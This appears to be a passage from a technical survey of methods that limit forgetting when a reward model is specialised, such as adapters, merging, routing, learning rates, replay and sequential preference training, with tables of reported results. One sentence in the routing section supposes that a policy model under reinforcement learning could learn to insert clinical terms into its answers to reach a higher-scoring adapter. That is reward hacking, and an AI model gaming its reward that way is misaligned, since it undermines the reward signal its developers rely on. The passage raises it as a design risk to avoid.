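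For an input $x$, the adapter adds a multiple of $BAx$ to the layer's output. The $r$ rows of $A$ are directions, and the output stays the same only if $x$ has no component along any of them. Hidden states from general prompts are unlikely to meet that condition, and even one direction can do a lot of harm. In the earlier shortcut example, medical training added 0.01 to the score for every word. If the hidden states already encode length along one direction, a rank-1 adapter can give the same bonus to poems and code.

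### Forgetting in robot reward models

The most direct test of whether adapters prevent forgetting in reward models comes from robotics. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted robots' reward models to a preferred style of movement and called the damage from full fine-tuning "catastrophic reward forgetting". These reward models score a robot's state and action at each moment. They learn from comparisons between short stretches of behavior, using the Bradley–Terry formula on the summed scores.

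In one simulated task, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer. The researchers generated 200 comparisons that favored closing it from the right and fine-tuned the whole reward model on them. The fine-tuned model gave high scores only in a narrow region. A robot trained on those scores learned to avoid the left but could fail at the main task, for example by pushing the table instead of the drawer.

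FLoRA freezes the reward model and trains rank-16 adapters in its hidden layers. The researchers compared it with full fine-tuning, SURF and co-training. SURF creates extra training data by cropping the comparisons and labeling new ones with the model's own confident predictions. Co-training adds the original comparisons to the new ones, so it is a form of replay. The table gives average rewards over five runs. The style reward is a penalty for being on the left, so the best possible score is 0.

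| Method | Original task, 200 pairs | Style, 200 pairs | Original task, 400 pairs | Style, 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3,506 | −126 | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2,432 | −29 | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2,971 | −18 | 3,412 | −10.7 |

With 400 comparisons, the adapter did better than full fine-tuning on both measures. With 200, it learned the style much less well but kept more of the original task, though that difference of 605 is smaller than the uncertainty of roughly 900 on each figure. Marta and colleagues report that the adapter's combined reward on this task was 19% higher than the other methods' on average. The combined reward is almost entirely the original reward, which is in the thousands, while the style penalty never exceeds 126.

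The wider results are more convincing. Across six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data, the adapter kept more of the original reward than full fine-tuning in all 12 cases and scored better on style in eight. It also kept more than co-training in 11 cases, although co-training did better on style in seven. At least with these settings, limiting the change usually preserved the original reward better than full access to the old data did.

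The adapter changed the reward function considerably. On the drawer task, the EPIC distance between the adapted reward and the original was 0.216, about two-thirds of the 0.327 measured after full fine-tuning. EPIC distance ignores differences between reward functions that don't change which behavior is best.

A real four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person was adapted with 100 comparisons to stay on one side. It reached its target position in 65% of 20 trials with the adapter, 75% with SURF and 10% with full fine-tuning. But the robot nearly collided in 40% of trials with SURF, compared with 10% with the adapter. A robot arm pushed a real drawer 2.58 cm with the adapter and 0.05 cm after full fine-tuning, though no method closed it completely.

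These results may not carry over to reward models for text. The robots' networks have three hidden layers of 256 units, so a rank-16 adapter trains 8,192 numbers for a matrix of 65,536, or 12.5%, compared with 0.8% for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The simulated annotators also based their choices on the sum of the original and style rewards, so the new comparisons still contained information about the old task, whereas medical pairs contain far less information about how to judge code. Finally, the results measure how well a robot performed after reinforcement learning, which depends on more than the reward model's accuracy.

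### Less forgetting or less learning?

Most evidence about adapters and forgetting comes from language models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study. It trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on those benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for a model with a rank-64 adapter. But the adapter model also learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems in HumanEval after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight.

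Some of the retention may therefore reflect reduced learning. Biderman and colleagues found that neither adapters nor full fine-tuning was better in general when compared at equal accuracy on the new task. In code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better, and after 16 epochs the benchmark averages were close, at 56.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 55.9% with full fine-tuning.

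Later work is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a sequence of text-classification tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so its extra learning must have more than made up for its extra forgetting.

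Studies disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the new task equally well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa, another small model, to equal accuracy on six classification tasks, and LoRA forgot less on all of them. Yang and colleagues, whose question-answering experiments linked forgetting to conflicting gradients, found no benefit from LoRA. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, both methods learned 168 new MMLU answers, while full fine-tuning forgot 188 old ones and LoRA forgot 176. On medical questions, LoRA forgot slightly more, 286 against 264. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting, and suggests that LoRA has an advantage only when the new task is very different from what the model already does.

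The strongest challenge comes from Liu, Wang and Zhang's *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026). They trained models with each method at a range of learning rates, saved them at several points in training, and plotted forgetting against learning. In GPT-2, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. They could reproduce the 2024 result by keeping only the learning rate that produced the most learning. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less. But their test on a 7-billion-weight model used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. Code, LoRA's most favorable case, remains untested at that size.

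A fair test for a reward model would copy this design. The team would train with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, each at several learning rates, then test the saved models on both medical and general pairs. Suppose the adapter reaches 78% on medical pairs and 83% on general ones, while full fine-tuning reaches 80% and 79%. You can't tell from these figures alone which method is better. If an earlier checkpoint of the fully fine-tuned model also has 78% and 83%, the adapter forgot less only because it learned less. The team should choose checkpoints on separate validation pairs, since the best of many checkpoints looks better than it is on the pairs used to choose it. The closest evidence for text reward models is the ANCHOR study, in which halving an adapter's rank improved transfer to unfamiliar datasets, but the study didn't measure forgetting.

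### Where adapters do their damage

Some of LoRA's forgetting comes from new directions it adds to weight matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that these directions, which they call intruder dimensions, resemble none of the originals, whereas full fine-tuning mostly adjusts directions that a matrix already amplifies strongly. In RoBERTa, the number of intruder dimensions correlated with forgetting at 0.97, and at high learning rates LoRA produced many of them and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

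The researchers then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a trained model. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. The repair needs no data, so a hospital without general preference pairs could try it on a reward model, but it would need some general test pairs to check whether it worked.

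Intruder dimensions also accumulate across successive adapters. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, the model lost earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, at every rank. A team that specializes a reward model in medicine and then in law should therefore be wary of merging one adapter after another.

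Many variants of LoRA are reported to give better results, but few comparisons are well controlled. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that propose such methods. Only nine clearly reported repeated training runs and the resulting uncertainty for both the new method and its main competitor. Li, Lu and Liu then compared six methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each and running each setting three times. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, usually learned somewhat more and forgot somewhat more. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the directions that the original model's weights amplify most, often forgot considerably more. In all six methods, restoring those directions reduced forgetting more on average than restoring the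 others.

### Adding a penalty to an adapter

Freezing and anchoring can also be combined. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the adapter alone, in a method called LaLoRA. Because the adapter is small, the method needs few importance values.

They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The general score below averages the same three kinds of benchmark that Biderman and colleagues used. "Equal penalty" treats every adapter weight as equally important.

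| Method | General benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty, set for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty, set for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA recovered 4 points of general accuracy and lost 0.8 points in mathematics, a loss within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that an ordinary adapter loses more general accuracy than necessary. When both methods were tuned to favor learning, a penalty applied equally to all weights did almost as well as LaLoRA, so the importance estimates made little difference at that setting. They help most under strong penalties, where the equal penalty lowered mathematics accuracy by 6.4 points.

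Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from one batch of each of the three benchmarks they later used to measure forgetting, which favors their method. But estimating it from only one benchmark also reduced forgetting on the other two. For a reward model, a few batches of general pairs might be enough. The researchers also propose that developers publish importance values with their models. For an adapter, the developer would also have to fix the random starting values of $A$, because the importance of each entry in $B$ depends on them.

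### What a margin analysis explains

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, offer a theory of why LoRA retains so much. They study a linear classifier whose new training inputs are orthogonal to the old ones and to each other, with a penalty on the size of the adapter. Let $\rho$ be the size of the original weights and $\Theta$ the size of the trained adapter. When the new task has the same classes as the old one, the classifier gains and loses the following shares of the best attainable margin on new data and of its earlier margin on old data:

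$$\text{gain} = \frac{\Theta}{\sqrt{\Theta^2+\rho^2}}, \qquad \text{loss} = 1-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\Theta^2+\rho^2}}.$$

An adapter half the size of the original weights gives a gain of 45% and a loss of 11%. An adapter the same size as the original weights gives a gain of 71% and a loss of 29%. A weaker penalty allows a larger adapter, so it raises both the gain and the loss.

These are normalized margins, which divide the raw margin by the total size of the weights. In the exactly orthogonal case, the adapter has no effect on old inputs, so their raw margins and the decisions on them stay the same. The loss in the formula comes entirely from the division. In a reward model, general scores would not change, so accuracy and raw margins on general prompts would not fall. Medical and general prompts share vocabulary, grammar and standards of quality, so their hidden states probably overlap far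 too much for this case to apply. The proof requires only that the adapter's rank be at least the number of classes in the new task, so it shows the benefit of separate inputs and a small update, not of a lower rank.

### Merging a reward model with a specialist

Merging combines finished models by averaging their weights, without further training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used it to give a general reward model knowledge of mathematics or code without training on preference pairs from either field. They averaged the reward model with a language model that others had fine-tuned on the subject:

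$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}.$$

The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring head, because the language model has none. With $\lambda = 0.35$, a weight of 0.8 in the language model and 0.2 in the reward model becomes 0.41. Both models must start from the same base model $\theta_{\text{base}}$. One can then rewrite the formula as

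$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{domain}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\theta_{\text{reward}}-\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

which shows the price of merging. At $\lambda = 0.35$, the merged model contains only 65% of the change that turned the base model into a reward model.

The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are language models for mathematics. The last row is for a reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on a small set of mathematics pairs from another benchmark.

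| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics pairs | 94.7 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 79.1 | 68.7 |

Merging with MAmmoTH raised accuracy in mathematics by 17 points and lowered it by about 3 points on hard chat and 1 on safety. When the reward models chose among 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, merging also raised the share of correct choices from 35.3% to 40.5%. A Mistral reward model improved more on RewardBench mathematics, from 55.0% to 85.0%, and lost 0.9 points on code.

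Lin and colleagues describe the losses as insignificant, but the general model was already below chance on hard chat and safety, so it had little accuracy to lose there. A stronger reward model would be a better test. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the particular field. MetaMath, a mathematics model, improved code judgment on RewardBench more than the code model did, although the code model did better on the second benchmark's code pairs.

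The fine-tuned model in the last row gained almost nothing on RewardBench mathematics, but it also forgot little and did better than the merged models on hard chat. The comparison therefore shows that merging improved mathematics more than fine-tuning did, but not that it better preserved the model's existing abilities.

On code pairs, the average difference between the scores of good and bad responses shrank steadily as $\lambda$ increased, even though accuracy at $\lambda = 0.35$ was higher than before merging. Part of this decrease may be only a change in the scale of the scores.

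With merging, the main difficulty is finding a suitable specialist model. A hospital needs a medical language model built on the same base as its reward model, and a few medical preference pairs to choose $\lambda$. Even then, the merged model gains medical knowledge rather than the preferences of the hospital's doctors. If the doctors want more cautious answers than other experts do, a specialist trained on medical questions won't necessarily add that preference.

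A team that does have specialized pairs can merge the general reward model with a version specialized on them. If the specialized version uses an adapter, merging only requires reducing the adapter's strength, since $W_0 + 0.75\,BA$ is three-quarters of the way from the general model to the specialized one. In the ANCHOR study, this setting improved transfer to both unfamiliar datasets but slightly reduced accuracy on the original one. Marta and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulated robot, where a stronger adapter improved style but reduced the original reward.

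Several adapters can also be merged into one model. Xu and colleagues derive a rule from their margin theory that gives each adapter a strength inversely proportional to its margin on its own task, so adapters with weak margins get more strength. On six groups of image and text classification tasks, the merged models kept 93.3% of the accuracy of separate adapters on average, compared with 92.9 to 93.2% for five other merging methods, so the choice of rule made little difference. Results varied much more between tasks. The merged model kept essentially all the accuracy on product reviews but only 66% on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs. These were classifiers, and a reward model's preferences could conflict more directly.

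### One adapter per specialty

A team can store a separate adapter for each specialty, instead of merging them, and switch on whichever one a prompt needs. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend this because it keeps intruder dimensions from accumulating. Training a legal adapter can't damage the medical one, and prompts outside every specialty go to the untouched general model.

A router has to choose the adapter. It may be a small classifier or a rule such as "every prompt from the cardiology website". Its mistakes then replace forgetting as the source of error. In the invented example from the section on measurement, the general model scored 85% on general pairs and 68% on medical ones, and the medical model scored 79% and 80%. If the router sends 5% of general prompts to the medical adapter, general accuracy falls by about $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ points. If it misses 10% of medical prompts,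 medical accuracy falls by $0.10 \times 12 = 1.2$ points. The actual losses could be larger, because a router is most likely to fail on borderline prompts, such as a question about health insurance or a poem about illness, where the two models may also disagree most.

The router should take only the prompt as input. If it also uses the response, it may send two responses to the same prompt to different adapters, whose scores are not comparable. During reinforcement learning, a language model could also learn to add clinical terms to its answers to reach an adapter that gives higher scores. Routing by prompt avoids both problems, but the adapters may still score on different scales, which would make the KL penalty stronger for some specialties than for others. Standardizing each adapter's scores on responses from its own specialty would reduce this difference.

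### Adapting through examples

A set of adapters covers only the specialties that the team planned for. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make the same objection to sets of reward models, which need new training to handle a new group's preferences. They propose including example preferences in the model's input so that the model can infer what the new group wants without changing its weights.

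In their theory, a list of features describes each response, and a list of weights $\theta$ describes a person's taste. If $\phi$ is the difference between two responses' features, the margin for that person is $\phi^\top\theta$. The model receives $N$ examples with labels $z_l = \pm 1$ and predicts the person's choice on a new pair from

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(\hat\mu^\top U\,\phi_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l.$$

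Training on many people sets the matrix $U$, which then stays fixed. The average $\hat\mu$ is the model's only information about a new person, and it understates strong preferences relative to weak ones. If examples differ by 1 in a single feature, the average label is 0.46 for someone who weights that feature at 1, and 0.96 for someone who weights it at 4. A multiplier that turns 0.46 into the correct weight of 1 turns 0.96 into only 2.1. For a person who weights accuracy at 4 and brevity at 1, the model would therefore treat accuracy as about twice as important as brevity instead of four times.

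Sun and colleagues prove that such errors can remain even with unlimited examples. They conclude that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only this one-layer model. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can recover the weights from how often people choose each response. In the same example, someone with a weight of 4 picks the response with more of the feature 98% of the time, and someone with a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time.

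Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average label and average response time $t$ on a pair give the margin directly:

$$\phi^\top\theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

The researchers tested this on simulated people with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. With choices alone, the model was 92.5% accurate for people like those in training and 69.4% accurate for people with different tastes. With response times added, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. The simulation used the same decision model as the theory, so it favors the method. The benefit was smaller on real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples, accuracy for unfamiliar people was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

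In-context adaptation keeps the general model intact when the examples are absent. However, the model has to process the examples every time it scores a response, and it has to be trained to use them. JudgeLM's trouble with worked examples showed that a model may lack this ability. Response times are also harder to interpret for long answers, because much of the time goes into reading. The food experiment used numerical ratings that participants had already given each item, whereas a reward model has to extract the relevant features from text. A hospital would also have to check whether medical examples in the input distort scores on unrelated prompts, just as it would with an adapter switched on.

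## Comparisons from continual learning of language models

No published experiment appears to compare replay, anchoring, adapters and merging on one general reward model for text. Researchers have run such comparisons on language models, usually by fine-tuning on a specialist task and measuring forgetting on general benchmarks. In some of these comparisons, the size of the training steps mattered more than the choice of method.

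### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied it in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* while training language models on MedCalc, where a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical quantity such as a stroke-risk score. The models trained on about 10,000 worked examples for 20 epochs. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc accuracy and tested its general ability on instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

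With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 55.8% on MedCalc and 38.1 on the general tests. With $10^{-6}$, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2. The lower rate therefore left the general score 31 points higher and the MedCalc score 2.4 points lower. The researchers point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting come from experiments at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or above.

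They also prove an upper bound on the general damage,

$$\text{damage} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement on the new task, $\lambda$ is the size of a step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound never promises zero damage. The proof treats fine-tuning as a gradual reweighting of next-token probabilities, which is an approximation.

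A very low learning rate also has drawbacks. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on 395,000 mathematics examples, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ worked best and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ held back learning. On MedCalc, one model needed about 12 epochs at $10^{-6}$ to reach its best score. That many epochs would be risky for a reward model, given the collapse Cohere saw in a second epoch.

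For judges that reason before their verdict, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found a similar trade-off at learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. At lower rates, a model generally kept its written reasoning for longer but learned less chemistry. The experiment had only one run per setting.

### Rankings that change between experiments

Lin and colleagues then compared remedies that need no old data. Weight averaging blends the original and fine-tuned model weights. FLOW gives less weight to training examples on which the original model has a high loss. Their own method, TALR, similarly gives less weight to hard tokens and updates these token weights throughout training. The table gives averages over the same three models.

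| Method | MedCalc, lower rate | General, lower rate | MedCalc, higher rate | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

No method removed the trade-off. Plain fine-tuning scored 31 points lower at the higher learning rate than at the lower one, and TALR recovered 12 of those points. The researchers also tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 on one model, but it changed almost nothing.

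The LoRA row is a poor guide to how LoRA performs. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so at these rates they barely learned the task. One of the three models also had the same general score, 12.41, at both rates, which looks more like an evaluation problem than forgetting.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested the same remedies on different tasks and tuned each remedy's settings. In one task, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model learned facts about 200 invented authors. The last column covers HaluEval, in which the model sees a correct and a hallucinated answer to a question and must pick the hallucinated one. Both columns of changes are in percentage points.

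| Method | New facts | General benchmarks | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −9.8 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | – |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −4.3 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5 | −15.7 | −7.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | +5.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | +3.3 |

The order is quite different here. LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Weight averaging preserved the least general ability, though it had preserved the most on MedCalc. TALR learned less and forgot more than plain fine-tuning at a small learning rate. Tuning explains part of the difference, because Prashant and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the new task, which favors versions of each method that learn a lot and forget a lot. The task also matters, because invented names are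 hard tokens by design and TALR slows the learning of hard tokens.

The small learning rate also gained less here, 12 points compared with 30 for plain fine-tuning. The researchers' alternative, FINCH, sets the rate during training in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is a smoothed average of the training loss, so steps are small while the loss is high and grow as it falls. Summed over two models and three tasks, plain fine-tuning lost 61.9 points on the general averages and FINCH lost 3.9.

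FINCH would be easy to try on a reward model, but the learning rate would change less with a ranking loss. If the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17, the learning rate only doubles. With few pairs, the loss also falls because the model memorizes them, so FINCH would raise the learning rate when training should stop.

### Mixing in general data

The remedies described so far use only the new data. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to replay general data while a model learns to reason. Phan's team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which handles images and text, on reasoning problems mixed with data on locating objects and reading text in images.

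Proportional mixing samples each dataset in proportion to its size, and uniform mixing samples all datasets equally. A third version limits the general data to half the volume of the reasoning data. A fourth adds a KL penalty to uniform mixing, so it doesn't test the penalty alone. RECAP, the researchers' method, samples uniformly but adjusts the weight of each training objective.

In the table, LISA tests whether the model can outline the object a question refers to, OCRBench v2 tests whether it can read text in images, and the other two columns test reasoning.

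| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Proportional mixing | 66.8 | 37.6 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Uniform mixing | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Small replay set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
| Uniform mixing and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

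Training on reasoning alone did little harm to general ability. Seven of nine benchmarks improved, OCRBench v2 fell by about a point, and LISA fell by 7.6 points. Every form of replay prevented the loss on LISA, which resembles the replayed data on locating objects. Replay was less reliable for reading text. Three of the mixes scored lower on OCRBench v2 than reasoning-only training did, even though the general data included text reading. The KL penalty raised that score by 1.5 points over uniform mixing but lowered each reasoning score by about 2 points.

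RECAP did best on all four, but its weighting rule doesn't easily explain the margin. The rule gives each objective a score $c + i$, where $c$ is the average loss in the previous stretch of training divided by the average in the current one, and $i$ measures how much the loss fluctuates. The weights are proportional to $e^{(c+i)/5}$. Once the losses level off, $c$ is near 1 for every objective, and an $i$ of 0.3 raises a weight by only 6%. Yet RECAP beat uniform mixing by 4.8 points on MathVerse. The main results don't include a range across repeated runs.

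The rule also responds the wrong way to forgetting. If the loss on general pairs rises from 0.3 to 0.4, $c$ drops to 0.75. The extra fluctuation partly compensates, but the general pairs still get about 3% less weight than if their loss had stayed flat. Phan and colleagues expect RECAP to help with preference training but didn't test it there.

### Learning one preference after another

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is closer to reward-model training because it uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. The score of a response is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a reference model.

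Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adapters on one kind of preference and then on another. They tried both orders on each of four datasets. The table shows accuracy on the preference learned first. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model favors the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no net change.

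| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 → 61.4 | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 → 55.4 | 0.73 → 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 4.05 → 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 0.93 → 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 → 95.9 | 14.07 → 16.93 |
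| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 → 57.4 | 0.62 → 1.23 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 8.20 → 15.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4 → 84.1 | 5.33 → 13.11 |

Whether the model forgot depended mostly on how the two preferences were related and how strongly the data expressed them. In UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone already produced 84.3% accuracy on honesty, so the second stage mostly repeated what the model had learned. In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, and training on each preference then reduced accuracy on the other.

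The average margin did not show all of the damage. When the PKU-SafeRLHF model learned harmlessness second, its average margin on helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. In HH-RLHF, when helpfulness came first, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the widest margins lost the most, whereas in UltraFeedback the widest margins grew the most.

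Bhandari and colleagues also looked for conflicting gradients. During the second stage, they measured the cosine between the gradients of the new and old preferences, which is −1 for exactly opposed gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average in each of the eight runs was between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition probably isn't the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift or the absence of the old data instead.

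That conclusion needs caution because the cosine missed a strong benefit and could also miss harm. In UltraFeedback, the second stage nearly doubled the margins on instruction following, so the new training clearly helped the old preference, but the cosine was only 0.004. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which pulls the cosine toward zero. In the question-answering experiments, which measured conflict for individual answers, conflict predicted forgetting well.

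In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference datasets in turn and compared their method with seven others. A DeepSeek model graded the responses. The final result is the average score across all six tasks after the last stage.

| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
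| Gradient episodic memory | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| O-LoRA (adapters in separate directions) | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| L2P (learned prompts, frozen model) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| CPPO (reweighted reinforcement learning) | −10.2 | 46.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks at once | – | 57.0 |

Ordinary replay was the best of the existing methods. L2P forgot nothing but finished last because it learned little. Gradient episodic memory, which projects gradients much as *HPSv3++* does, forgot slightly more than plain sequential training but reached a higher final score.

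LifeAlign combines replay with two other parts. One multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability of the annotator's choice. This nearly stops training on pairs with wide margins. At a margin of 3, the gradient is less than 1% of DPO's. At a margin of 0, the multiplier is only 0.25, although the paper describes the loss as nearly identical to DPO's for pairs the model hasn't learned.

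The other part edits the adapter after each task. It keeps the strongest directions in the weight change, enough to account for 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then halves whatever overlaps with the changes from earlier tasks and adds the result to the model. In the ablation, this editing improved backward transfer more than the new loss did. Backward transfer was −7.0 with replay alone, −4.5 with the new loss added, −0.01 with the editing added, and +1.3 with both.

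LifeAlign's final score was higher than replay's by 8.3 points with Qwen as the base model, 3.5 with Llama and 0.7 with Mistral. All of these scores measure the quality of the text the models write, so they don't show how well the models rank responses.

*COPR*, an earlier attempt at learning preferences in sequence, has an extension that comes closer to a reward model. It adds a scoring head to the language model and trains it with the ranking loss, so the model can rank new responses without human labels. COPR replays 1% of the data from earlier tasks. But its benchmarks use outside preference models to grade the language model's responses, so they don't measure whether the scoring head forgets.

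### Do these results apply to reward models?

The argument for applying them has four premises:

- Reward models and language models have the same backbone.
- Narrow training damages both through the same cause.
- A remedy that acts on this cause in a language model also acts on it in a reward model.
- Less forgetting on language benchmarks means less forgetting in preference accuracy.

Reward models and language models have nearly the same backbone, but they differ in the scoring head. The language models in these experiments kept their trained output layer, whereas a team specializing a reward model may attach a new head. Training with a new head distorts the backbone's features even when the steps are tiny, so a smaller learning rate won't prevent it. The comparisons above include no similar effect. A reward model's general judgment also comes partly from its general training stage, which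 is far shorter than pretraining. What it learns in that stage may be easier to overwrite, but these experiments don't measure that.

Forgetting in language models and reward models has only some causes in common. In both, new training changes weights that old abilities depend on. But a language model is trained on a target for every token, while a reward model's ranking loss constrains only one score difference per pair, which leaves the hidden states much freer to change.

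Training on a single label may also do less harm to a model's general abilities. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify how well a product matches a shopper's search. When the training text included reasoning, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was clearly better than $5 \times 10^{-6}$. When it contained only the label, the two rates worked about equally well. Their theory attributes this to the number of hard tokens. In that theory, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of that number, so an example with 25 hard tokens needs steps a fifth as large as an example with one. Reward models may therefore tolerate higher learning rates than judges that learn to write reasoning.

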